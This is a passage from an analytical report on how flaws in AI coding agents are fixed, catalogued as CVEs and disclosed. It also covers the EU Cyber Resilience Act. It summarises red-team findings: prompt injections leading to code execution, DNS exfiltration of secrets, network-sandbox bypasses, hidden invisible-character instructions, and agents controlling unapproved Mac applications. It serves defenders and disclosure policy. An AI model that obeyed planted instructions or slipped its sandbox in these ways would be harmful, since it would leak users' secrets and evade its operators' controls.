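The medium rating covers only the third flaw. That flaw let an attacker send data out, but the attacker also had to plant text where the agent would read it, and the agent had to have access to something worth stealing. Underhill calls the flaws in the three vendors' agents critical. A security team that read only the CVE record would learn about a moderate leak but not about the code execution that Meged achieved in the first round.

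Anthropic was also repairing a different weakness in the same Action. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, had found a way for a stranger to take over a vulnerable public project by opening a single issue. Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days of receiving the report in January and kept hardening the Action through the spring, up to version 1.0.94. It rated the severity of the flaws 7.8 and paid a bounty.

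According to GMO Flatt Security, one of the Action's modes had an extra check on who had started the job, but another lacked it. Developers often leave this kind of gap when they add a check to the feature where a problem first appeared and overlook another feature that does the same thing.

### A flaw shared by three code editors

A vendor can fix a flaw in one product while the flaw remains in another that uses the same code. Cursor and Google's Antigravity are both built on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). When one of these companies fixes a flaw in the shared code only in its own copy, users of the other editors remain exposed.

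AISLE, a company that uses AI to search for flaws, found such a mistake in VS Code in autumn 2025. A malicious link could run commands on a programmer's computer after one click, with no approval prompt. Cursor had the same flaw, and AISLE reported it to both Microsoft and Cursor. In 2026 the flaw also turned up in Google's Antigravity, and AISLE reported it. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovers a One-Click RCE Vulnerability*, Cursor and Google fixed their editors as soon as they received the reports, and Microsoft fixed VS Code "somewhat later".

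Cursor's quick repair did not protect Antigravity's users. Fort doesn't say when Microsoft released its own fix, so it is unclear whether Google could have used it. If VS Code was still vulnerable when the flaw reached Antigravity, Google had no upstream fix to copy, and Microsoft's delay exposed Google's users. If Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, Google exposed them by falling behind on updates to the code it builds on.

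The CVE Program's rules help only partly. Under rule 4.2.16.6, a vendor that is a CNA and learns of a flaw in another supplier's code must notify that supplier. If the supplier is also a CNA, it gets the first chance to assign an identifier. But the notification rules don't require the supplier to warn every company that has built a product on its code, and Microsoft may not know them all.

A published CVE record could fill that gap. Products that share faulty code share an identifier, so a record published in 2025 could have named VS Code and Cursor and given Google's engineers a reason to check Antigravity. Fort mentions no CVE identifier or fixed versions, and recommends updating to the latest release. That is good advice for an individual programmer, but a company that tests each release before installing it can't tell whether its current version is safe.

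### One identifier or two

Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning a CVE identifier to each vulnerability, not to each fix. Halden should therefore assign three identifiers when it repairs three separate flaws in one release, but it normally needs only one for a flaw that takes several releases to repair.

Under the CVE Program's Rule 4.2.8, a CNA may treat the "residual insecurity" left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, and may give it a new identifier or use an existing one. The rule uses "may" throughout, so Halden can decide.

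Other rules offer some guidance. CNAs should assign different identifiers to flaws that developers can fix independently (4.2.11), and a single identifier if the CNA can't tell whether they can be (4.2.12). Suppose Halden corrects Tern's command checker, but the checker still misjudges a slight variation on Ines's command. That looks like the same flaw, partly repaired, and Halden could reasonably keep the old identifier. If the checker now works perfectly but another feature in Tern runs commands without passing them through the checker, Halden has to change a different piece of code, so a new identifier makes more sense.

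The choice affects customers who have pinned Tern to a version. Suppose Halden releases version 2.4.1 on day 45 to fix CVE-1900-40417, Ines finds on day 80 that the fix is incomplete, and Halden releases 2.4.2 on day 100. One team at the bank has pinned Tern to 2.4.1 because it believes the flaw is gone. Another team is still on 2.3.9. The table shows what the bank's scanner reports to each team after day 100, assuming it reads the CVE records correctly.

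| What Halden does | Team on 2.4.1 | Team on 2.3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns a new identifier, CVE-1900-40533 | A new alert, with 2.4.2 as the fixed version | Two alerts, one naming 2.4.1 as fixed and the other 2.4.2 |
| Keeps the old identifier and corrects the fixed version to 2.4.2 | The old alert returns | One alert, with 2.4.2 as the fixed version |
| Keeps the old identifier and leaves the record unchanged | No alert | One alert that recommends 2.4.1, which is still vulnerable |
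| Never assigned an identifier to either problem | No alert | No alert |

A new identifier is the hardest to overlook. Updating the old record brings back an alert with the right information, but the team on 2.4.1 closed that ticket weeks ago. Its staff may mistake the alert for a scanner error, or their software may hide it because someone already marked it as resolved. An updated record does keep the whole history in one place, though, and the team on 2.3.9 gets one clear instruction instead of two conflicting ones.

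If Halden assigns a new identifier, it can reduce the confusion by explaining in the new record that version 2.4.1 fixed only part of the original flaw. Rule 4.1.14 recommends this kind of explanation when it is useful.

Leaving the old record unchanged is the worst choice for customers who rely on scanners, because the team on 2.3.9 may test and install a version that doesn't protect it. CNAs should update a record when important information changes, but this is only a recommendation, so Halden could leave the outdated record in place.

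The fuller fix for CVE-2026-33017 in Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents, came in version 1.9.0, after 1.8.1. A scanner that treated 1.8.1 as safe would miss copies that still needed an update, so it would have to use 1.9.0 as the boundary.

Meged's third Claude Code flaw is properly recorded. OSV's machine-readable version of the record, *CVE-2026-54316*, lists 0.2.54 as the first affected version and 2.1.163 as the first fixed one. A team pinned to any version in between should get an alert with the right remedy if its scanner covers Claude Code. According to the advisory, which GitLab reproduces, users with automatic updates already have the fix and everyone else should update.

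The Claude Code Action complicates this because it has its own version numbers, so a team may know which version of the Action it runs but not which version of Claude Code it contains. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), the record for a flaw in the Action itself, links to release 1.0.74. A team that updated to that release and stayed there might see no further alert for that flaw, but it would lack any hardening Anthropic added between 1.0.74 and 1.0.94.

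Claude Code's network sandbox, which limits the websites the agent can contact, is a case where there is no CVE record to consult. Anthropic made the sandbox generally available on 20 October 2025 and fixed one bypass on 26 November. According to SecurityWeek, a second bypass had existed since the launch. Aonan Guan reported it in April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate.

Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the second bypass before Guan's report arrived. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* says Anthropic published the fix in the sandbox's code on 27 March and shipped it to users in version 2.1.88. SecurityWeek, following Guan, gives 2.1.90 as the first safe version. A CVE record could have resolved the discrepancy, but without one, 2.1.90 or later is the safer choice.

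The two flaws were separate, so the November repair may have fully fixed the one it addressed. But a team that pinned Claude Code to the version with that repair would have had a faulty sandbox for at least another 121 days, and a scanner that relied on CVE records would have had no entry for the second bypass.

### Why vendors release partial fixes

David C warned that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, so vendors can't wait for one. A vendor that released only complete fixes would leave its users with no protection.

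A quick partial fix can also prevent most of the harm while engineers work on a complete one. Suppose attackers successfully attack Tern's users ten times a day and a complete fix takes 90 days. Without a partial fix, they succeed 900 times. If Halden releases a partial fix after four days and it stops 90% of the attacks, they succeed 40 times before the release and 86 times after it, for a total of 126.

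This calculation assumes that attackers don't adapt. If they find another route 30 days after the partial fix and return to ten successes a day, the total rises to 630. The partial fix still helps, but only for about a month, so Halden has to keep working on the complete one.

Anthropic had a strong reason to act quickly on RyotaK's January report. Its own project for the Claude Code Action used the vulnerable setup, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the Action and spread it to the projects that use it. Delaying the four-day fix until the spring hardening was ready would have been hard to defend.

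Strict limits also make agents less useful. Praetorian argues that constant prompts defeat the purpose of automation. It also argues that effective sandboxing for coding agents "might be fundamentally impossible", because an agent needs access to real files, including secret keys and private source code. A programmer who wants an agent to repair a database connection, for example, may have to let it use the database.

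But this argument is much weaker for narrow jobs. An agent that labels bug reports doesn't need a database password, and one that summarises a project needs to read files but not run programs. Vendors can also give up some usefulness in one setting and keep it elsewhere. Anthropic removed the command shell from an agent that strangers could reach through GitHub, without having to remove it for every programmer who uses Claude Code at home.

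These are good reasons to release a partial fix, but not to describe it as complete. If Halden announced that version 2.4.1 blocks the reported attack and that work on the command checker continues, the bank could update and still forbid Tern from opening unfamiliar projects. The bank would have a reason to lift that restriction if Halden announced only that the flaw was fixed.

### Evidence that a fix is complete

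The first test of a fix is to repeat the original attack. CodeAnt AI, a security company, found that Claude Code could control Mac applications that the user had not approved. In its demonstration, the user had approved only a harmless test program, but the agent completed all 11 actions, including some in the Mac's file manager and command window. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.7 and fixed it in version 2.1.243. A retest confirmed the fix, according to CodeAnt AI's *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS*, which was published before the CVE identifier and advisory were ready.

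A successful retest shows the vendor has closed the reported route, but it provides little evidence about other routes. Each of Anthropic's patches presumably stopped the attack Meged had just reported, but Meged twice found another route.

To give stronger evidence that a fix is complete, a vendor should first explain what caused the flaw. If Halden explains that Tern's checker misread one kind of command, and publishes the corrected code, outsiders can look for the same mistake in each of Tern's modes, on each operating system and in each product that shares the code. RyotaK's finding shows why they should check the modes, and AISLE's shows why they should check the related products. Halden should also keep an automated test for the flaw, so that a later release doesn't bring it back.

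Testers can also check whether a fix relies on the model's judgement by telling the agent directly to do the harmful thing, as Cymulate's researchers did with Codex. If Tern still can't read the password file when its own user orders it to, the protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so new wording or a new model won't reopen that route. When a vendor says it has removed a permission, this test is easy to run and its result is hard to dispute.

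It's harder to show that a fix is complete if it relies on the model refusing planted instructions. Even a long series of failed attacks covers only the wordings and the model version tested. An attacker can try other wordings, and Halden would need to repeat the test whenever it replaced the model.

Skilled outsiders try more attacks than a fixed set of tests does, because people like Meged change their approach after each patch. Anthropic encouraged this by paying for each of Meged's reports. Before announcing a fix, a vendor could ask the original reporter to spend a week looking for another way to exploit the flaw, then publish what the reporter tried. If the reporter found nothing, users would still have no guarantee that the fix was complete, but they would know which attacks had been tested.

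## What users are told, and what reporters can do when a vendor does not act

Even after a complete fix, users have to act if an attacker may already have used the flaw. Someone whose agent leaked a password last month has to change that password, even if the agent has since updated itself. They first have to learn about the flaw, and how likely they are to do so depends on how the vendor announces it.

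### Forms of public notice

| Notice | Who will probably learn of the flaw | Who will probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory with a CVE identifier | Teams that use scanners; people who read advisories | Individual users who do neither |
| Advisory without a CVE identifier | People who follow the vendor's security page | Teams that work only from CVE data |
| Release note | Users who read about each new version | Almost everyone else |
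| Change to the documentation | People setting up the agent for the first time | People who have already set it up |
| Silent update | Nobody, unless the finder publishes | Everyone else |

Anthropic and AWS notified users differently about the same attack. In 2025, Johann Rehberger found that Claude Code could leak secrets through DNS lookups, which it ran without asking the user. In his conference talk *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), Rehberger says he told Anthropic on 26 May. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity, reported it fixed on 6 June and assigned CVE-2025-55284. The attack also worked on Amazon Q, which AWS fixed, but its bulletin did not include a CVE identifier. A company scanning its laptops for known CVEs could therefore have found old copies of Claude Code but not equally exposed copies of Amazon Q.

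Some projects publish advisories faster than CNAs can assign them CVE identifiers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, had published more than 255 advisories on GitHub by the time of Ristig and Hill's *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (2026). Many had no CVE identifier, but GitHub gives each advisory its own identifier, so tools that read GitHub's data can still find them.

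A vendor can give users much of the information in an advisory through a release note, if it mentions that the new version fixes a security flaw and how serious the flaw was. Halden described its change as "improved command validation", without mentioning a security flaw or its severity.

Documentation can warn users before they start using an agent, but it usually describes a type of risk rather than a specific faulty version. Rehberger showed that a web page could get Claude to download and run malware while Claude was operating a computer. Anthropic had already warned users about this risk in a disclaimer, so it closed his report as informative, and users had no fixed version to install.

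Vendors can also email the customers a flaw affects, as Anthropic did before it moved Claude Code's settings on Windows. Email reaches people who never read advisories, provided the vendor knows who they are.

Vendors differ in how much they disclose about flaws in hosted products. Microsoft patched a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot on 18 August 2026, eight months after the finder reported it, and listed it in its public update guide as CVE-2026-24301, according to The Hacker News. By November 2025, Google had fixed a flaw in Gemini Enterprise that could send a company's data to an attacker. The security company Noma, which had reported the flaw in June, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details of the fix.

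Automatic updates make a notice less necessary for some flaws. If every copy of Tern updates itself within hours and the flaw could only crash the program, users lose little when Halden says nothing. If the flaw could leak keys, users need to know when they were exposed, however quickly the update arrived. Halden could reasonably skip the notice if it could confirm from its logs that nobody had exploited the flaw, but it often can't see what an agent did on a user's laptop.

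### Rehberger's month of disclosures

If a vendor stops answering, the reporter can set a deadline and publish the findings once it has passed, so that users at least know to protect themselves.

Rehberger did this in August 2025, when he published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, mostly about coding agents. The series announcement, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), reported that every coding agent he had reviewed had vulnerabilities. He had told the vendors about them beforehand. Some fixed flaws within days, others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying.

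The table sorts the posts listed in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* by how things stood when each one appeared.

| Status at publication | Posts | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 9 | Amp (3), Amazon Q (3), Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Kiro |
| Vendor acknowledged the report, then stopped answering | 6 | Devin (3), Windsurf (3) |
| Vendor knew of the flaw but had announced no fix | 2 | Google's Jules (2) |
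| Uncertain | 10 | ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Cline, Manus, OpenHands (2), Anthropic's file server for agents, Jules, Windsurf |
| Not about one vendor's flaw | 2 | Research agents in general; a demonstration of a self-spreading attack |

Vendors had fixed the flaws in 9 of the 17 posts with a clear status, and in 33% to 70% of all 27 posts about a particular product, depending on the status of the other 10. Cursor's flaw was probably fixed, since it already had a CVE identifier. The report behind the fourth Windsurf post probably went unanswered like the others, because Rehberger had sent Windsurf all his findings on the same day. These are counts of posts, so a vendor with three posts is counted three times.

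Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 posts and was alarmed by how many flaws remained unfixed after 90 or 120 days. He suspected that vendors had mostly left flaws alone when fixing them would make a product much less useful. This is a good explanation for Jules, which had unrestricted internet access. According to Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, Google closed one of Rehberger's reports after 12 days as an issue it was already tracking, then didn't answer his questions about when it would be fixed.

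Usefulness explains much less about Windsurf, a code editor. One of its flaws let an attacker hide instructions in invisible characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* notes that Amp and Amazon Q had already dealt with such characters. It's hard to see what their users lost as a result.

Cognition, which makes Devin, bought Windsurf in July 2025. Rehberger reported the Devin flaws on 6 April and still had no answer about a fix more than 120 days later, according to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* (2025). The sale may have disrupted the handling of his Windsurf reports, which he sent on 30 May, but HiddenLayer got no reply to a report it sent after the sale. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes a Windsurf flaw that leaked secrets even with automatic execution switched off. HiddenLayer emailed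 the vendor on 1 August, wrote again two weeks later and published on 17 October, 77 days after its first email.

In its reporting policy, Cognition promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours and asks reporters to hold off on publishing. It also promises to fix valid flaws as quickly as possible but gives no deadline, so reporters who hear nothing more have to set their own.

Reporters can agree to a later publication date when a vendor keeps them informed. Google finished the code for one fix in August 2025 but still had to release it, and in September it asked Tenable, which had reported the flaw, to publish on 1 October. Tenable agreed three days later (Tenable, 2025). A reporter who isn't told why a fix is delayed has much less reason to wait. Mindgard gave Cursor 211 days before publishing, and Cursor announced a fix only afterwards.

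### Asking another organisation for an identifier

Vulnerability scanners don't pick up blog posts, so a reporter who publishes one may also want a CVE identifier. If the vendor doesn't assign one, another CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may, as VulnCheck did for Mindgard's Cursor finding.

The resulting record may be poor. CVE-2025-36730 covers a flaw in Windsurf that let a file's name act as an instruction to the agent. GCVE (2025) reproduces the entry from GitHub's advisory database, which links to the research page of Tenable, the company that found the flaw. GitHub had not reviewed the entry, which misspells Windsurf's name and lists no affected products. The description mentions version 1.10.7, but a tool that reads only the structured fields would match nothing. Outsiders can put a flaw in the catalogue, but they often have to guess which versions have it and which contain a fix.

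### The CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies

AI companies also find many flaws in other people's software. disclose.io's weekly bulletin, *Policy Pulse* (2026), cites an Anthropic dashboard that showed 2,300 findings disclosed to others but only 462 identifiers. It also reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, accepted only one of five vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Five is a tiny sample, but the result shows why the CVE Program might want tighter rules for such finders.

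The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* allows participating companies, for an initial six months, to assign identifiers to flaws they find in other suppliers' products. A person must validate each finding, and the company must check for duplicates, provide reproducible evidence and, where feasible, propose a fix. The company must not assign an identifier if the only vulnerable installations are unsupported or have no meaningful real-world relevance.

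What a participant may do depends on who supplies the product:

| Supplier | What the participant may do |
|---|---|
| Is a CNA | Must not assign an identifier |
| Names another organisation's CNA in its security policy | Must work with that CNA, unless restrictive terms make this impossible |
| Any other supplier that isn't a CNA | May assign and publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so |

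The pilot therefore does not let anyone bypass a refusal by Anthropic, OpenAI or Amazon, all of which are CNAs, to assign an identifier. If OpenAI found a flaw in Claude Code, it would have to ask Anthropic for an identifier. If Anthropic refused, OpenAI would have to use the ordinary dispute procedure, as Ines would.

The pilot could help more with small vendors that don't answer security reports. The CVE Program recommends that participants choose products from unresponsive suppliers and products that no supplier CNA covers. Ines couldn't take part herself, but a participant might find the same flaw in a small vendor's agent.

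The 72-hour limit gives a supplier very little time to write and release a fix. Participants must also warn suppliers before publishing and minimise the time users are exposed to an unfixed flaw. They presumably shouldn't publish on the fourth day just because the terms allow it, but the terms don't require them to wait longer.

### Going to a coordinator

A coordinator can approach a vendor on the reporter's behalf. According to Longpre and colleagues, CERT/CC does this for any company's products, and its form lets the reporter remain anonymous. The form has 13 compulsory fields, three times as many as OpenAI's form does. A form they examined from the US agency CISA is less suited to an unexploited flaw, because organisations use it to report security incidents. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that these coordinators existed.

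Each EU member state designates a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to coordinate disclosure. Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, will let anyone report a flaw to one of these teams or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The recipient must keep the information confidential, and reporting can't by itself increase the reporter's liability. But the teams may handle vendors' mandatory reports first.

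Ines can't yet use the EU's new reporting platform for this. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), updated on 15 October, says the platform accepts only compulsory reports for now and will accept voluntary ones in a later phase. She could still contact a national team directly.

A coordinator may know whom to contact at a company that has ignored a reporter's emails. It can also disclose the vulnerability on its own schedule, as CERT/CC does, but neither CERT/CC nor Ines can make Halden change Tern's code.

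### FLARE-AI

A reporter who finds a flaw that affects several AI products may have to fill in a different form for each vendor. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, so that reporters would need to fill in only one.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Sending such material can be a crime, so a "yes" to the last question stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the right authorities. The other answers determine which further questions appear. Ines would answer no, yes and no, then see questions about the attacker's aims and resources. Only six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

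FLARE-AI turns a reporter's answers into a file that both people and software can read. The reporter can download the file and send it privately, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and flaw databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected product and the type of flaw. It doesn't store the report by default. It is meant to save the kind of work Pillar Security did when it sent nearly the same Docker finding to Cursor, OpenAI and Google.

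Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most fields in the form are optional because reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one. The security researchers among the experts used early prototypes to report real flaws they had found before. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team corrected both.

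These sessions tested whether the form was clear. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI produces more reports, speeds up triage or improves coordination.

FLARE-AI makes it easier to report a flaw to a coordinator at the same time as the vendor, so that someone else knows how long the vendor has been silent. It cannot force the vendor to act on the report, and each extra recipient could leak the flaw before it is fixed.

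### Legal duties in the EU

None of these options requires a vendor to tell its users anything. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes companies' approach to disclosure until now as mainly voluntary. The Cyber Resilience Act changes this in two stages. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), vendors have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

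| Situation | Vendor's main duties | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a flaw, with no evidence of an attack | Handle it effectively, under a coordinated disclosure policy | 11 December 2027 |
| Reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor exploited the flaw | Warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround; inform affected users | 11 September 2026 |
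| A severe security incident affects the product | Warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that; inform affected users | 11 September 2026 |

The Act's text on EUR-Lex defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has exploited "in a system without permission of the system owner". Ines tested Tern on her own practice project, so her report doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. Rehberger's demonstrations wouldn't have triggered it either.

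Suppose Halden finds on day 20 that a stranger has used the same flaw to steal a customer's passwords. It must warn the authorities by day 21 and send details by day 23. If it releases the fix on day 45, the final report is due by day 59. Halden must also tell the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and anything they can do about it. The Act sets no fixed deadline for this, but if Halden takes too long, the national teams it notified may tell users themselves. Tern's users could therefore learn of the flaw before day 45, even if Ines keeps it secret until then.

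Severe incidents include break-ins that let someone put malicious code into a product. If an attacker had used RyotaK's finding to tamper with Anthropic's own Claude Code Action, that would probably count as one today.

The reporting duties apply once a vendor becomes aware of an attack, and attacks on agents can be hard to notice. An attacker may steal a password through a command that looks like part of the agent's normal work. A vendor that never examines such cases may have nothing to report. ENISA refers vendors to the European Commission's guidance on when they count as aware.

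The Act covers free agents as well as paid ones if the vendor supplies them in the EU as part of its business. It also covers products that were on sale before the law took effect. Codex CLI, Claude Code, Cursor and Kiro run on the user's machine and should be covered. If a product needs processing on the vendor's servers to perform one of its functions, the Act treats that processing as part of the product, which would include the model behind Tern. It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent that exists only as a website.

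The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include a model's tendency to follow planted instructions. A vendor that closes a prompt injection report as expected behaviour might still have to notify the authorities if criminals later use the attack.

From December 2027, the Act will also apply to unexploited flaws. Vendors will need a disclosure policy and a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI companies had no reporting channel, and those that sell covered products in the EU will need one. A vendor that finds a flaw in a component will have to tell the component's maker and share any fix it has written, so Cursor would have to tell Microsoft about a flaw in the code they share. Annex I also requires vendors to publish information about fixed vulnerabilities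 once an update is available, though they may delay publication when the delay is justified. This will make silent updates to covered products much harder to defend, although the Act doesn't require a CVE identifier.

### Unfinished software under the Act

Under Article 4(3), EU countries may not block unfinished software for failing to meet the Act's requirements, provided that the vendor offers it only for as long as testing requires. The vendor must also show a visible notice that the software doesn't comply and won't be available for any purpose other than testing.

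A preview label alone doesn't meet these conditions. Many vendors invite people to use previews for real work and don't announce an end date. AWS kept Kiro in preview for four months, which could count as a limited period, but two years probably wouldn't count if companies were building products with the agent during that time.

The article also doesn't mention the duty to report exploited flaws, and that duty has no exception for previews. In any case, Article 4(3) doesn't apply yet. Under the Act's final provisions, reproduced in Prighter (2024), only the reporting duties and the rules on assessment bodies take effect before December 2027. A vendor that learns today of an attack on its public preview should therefore assume it has 24 hours to warn the authorities.
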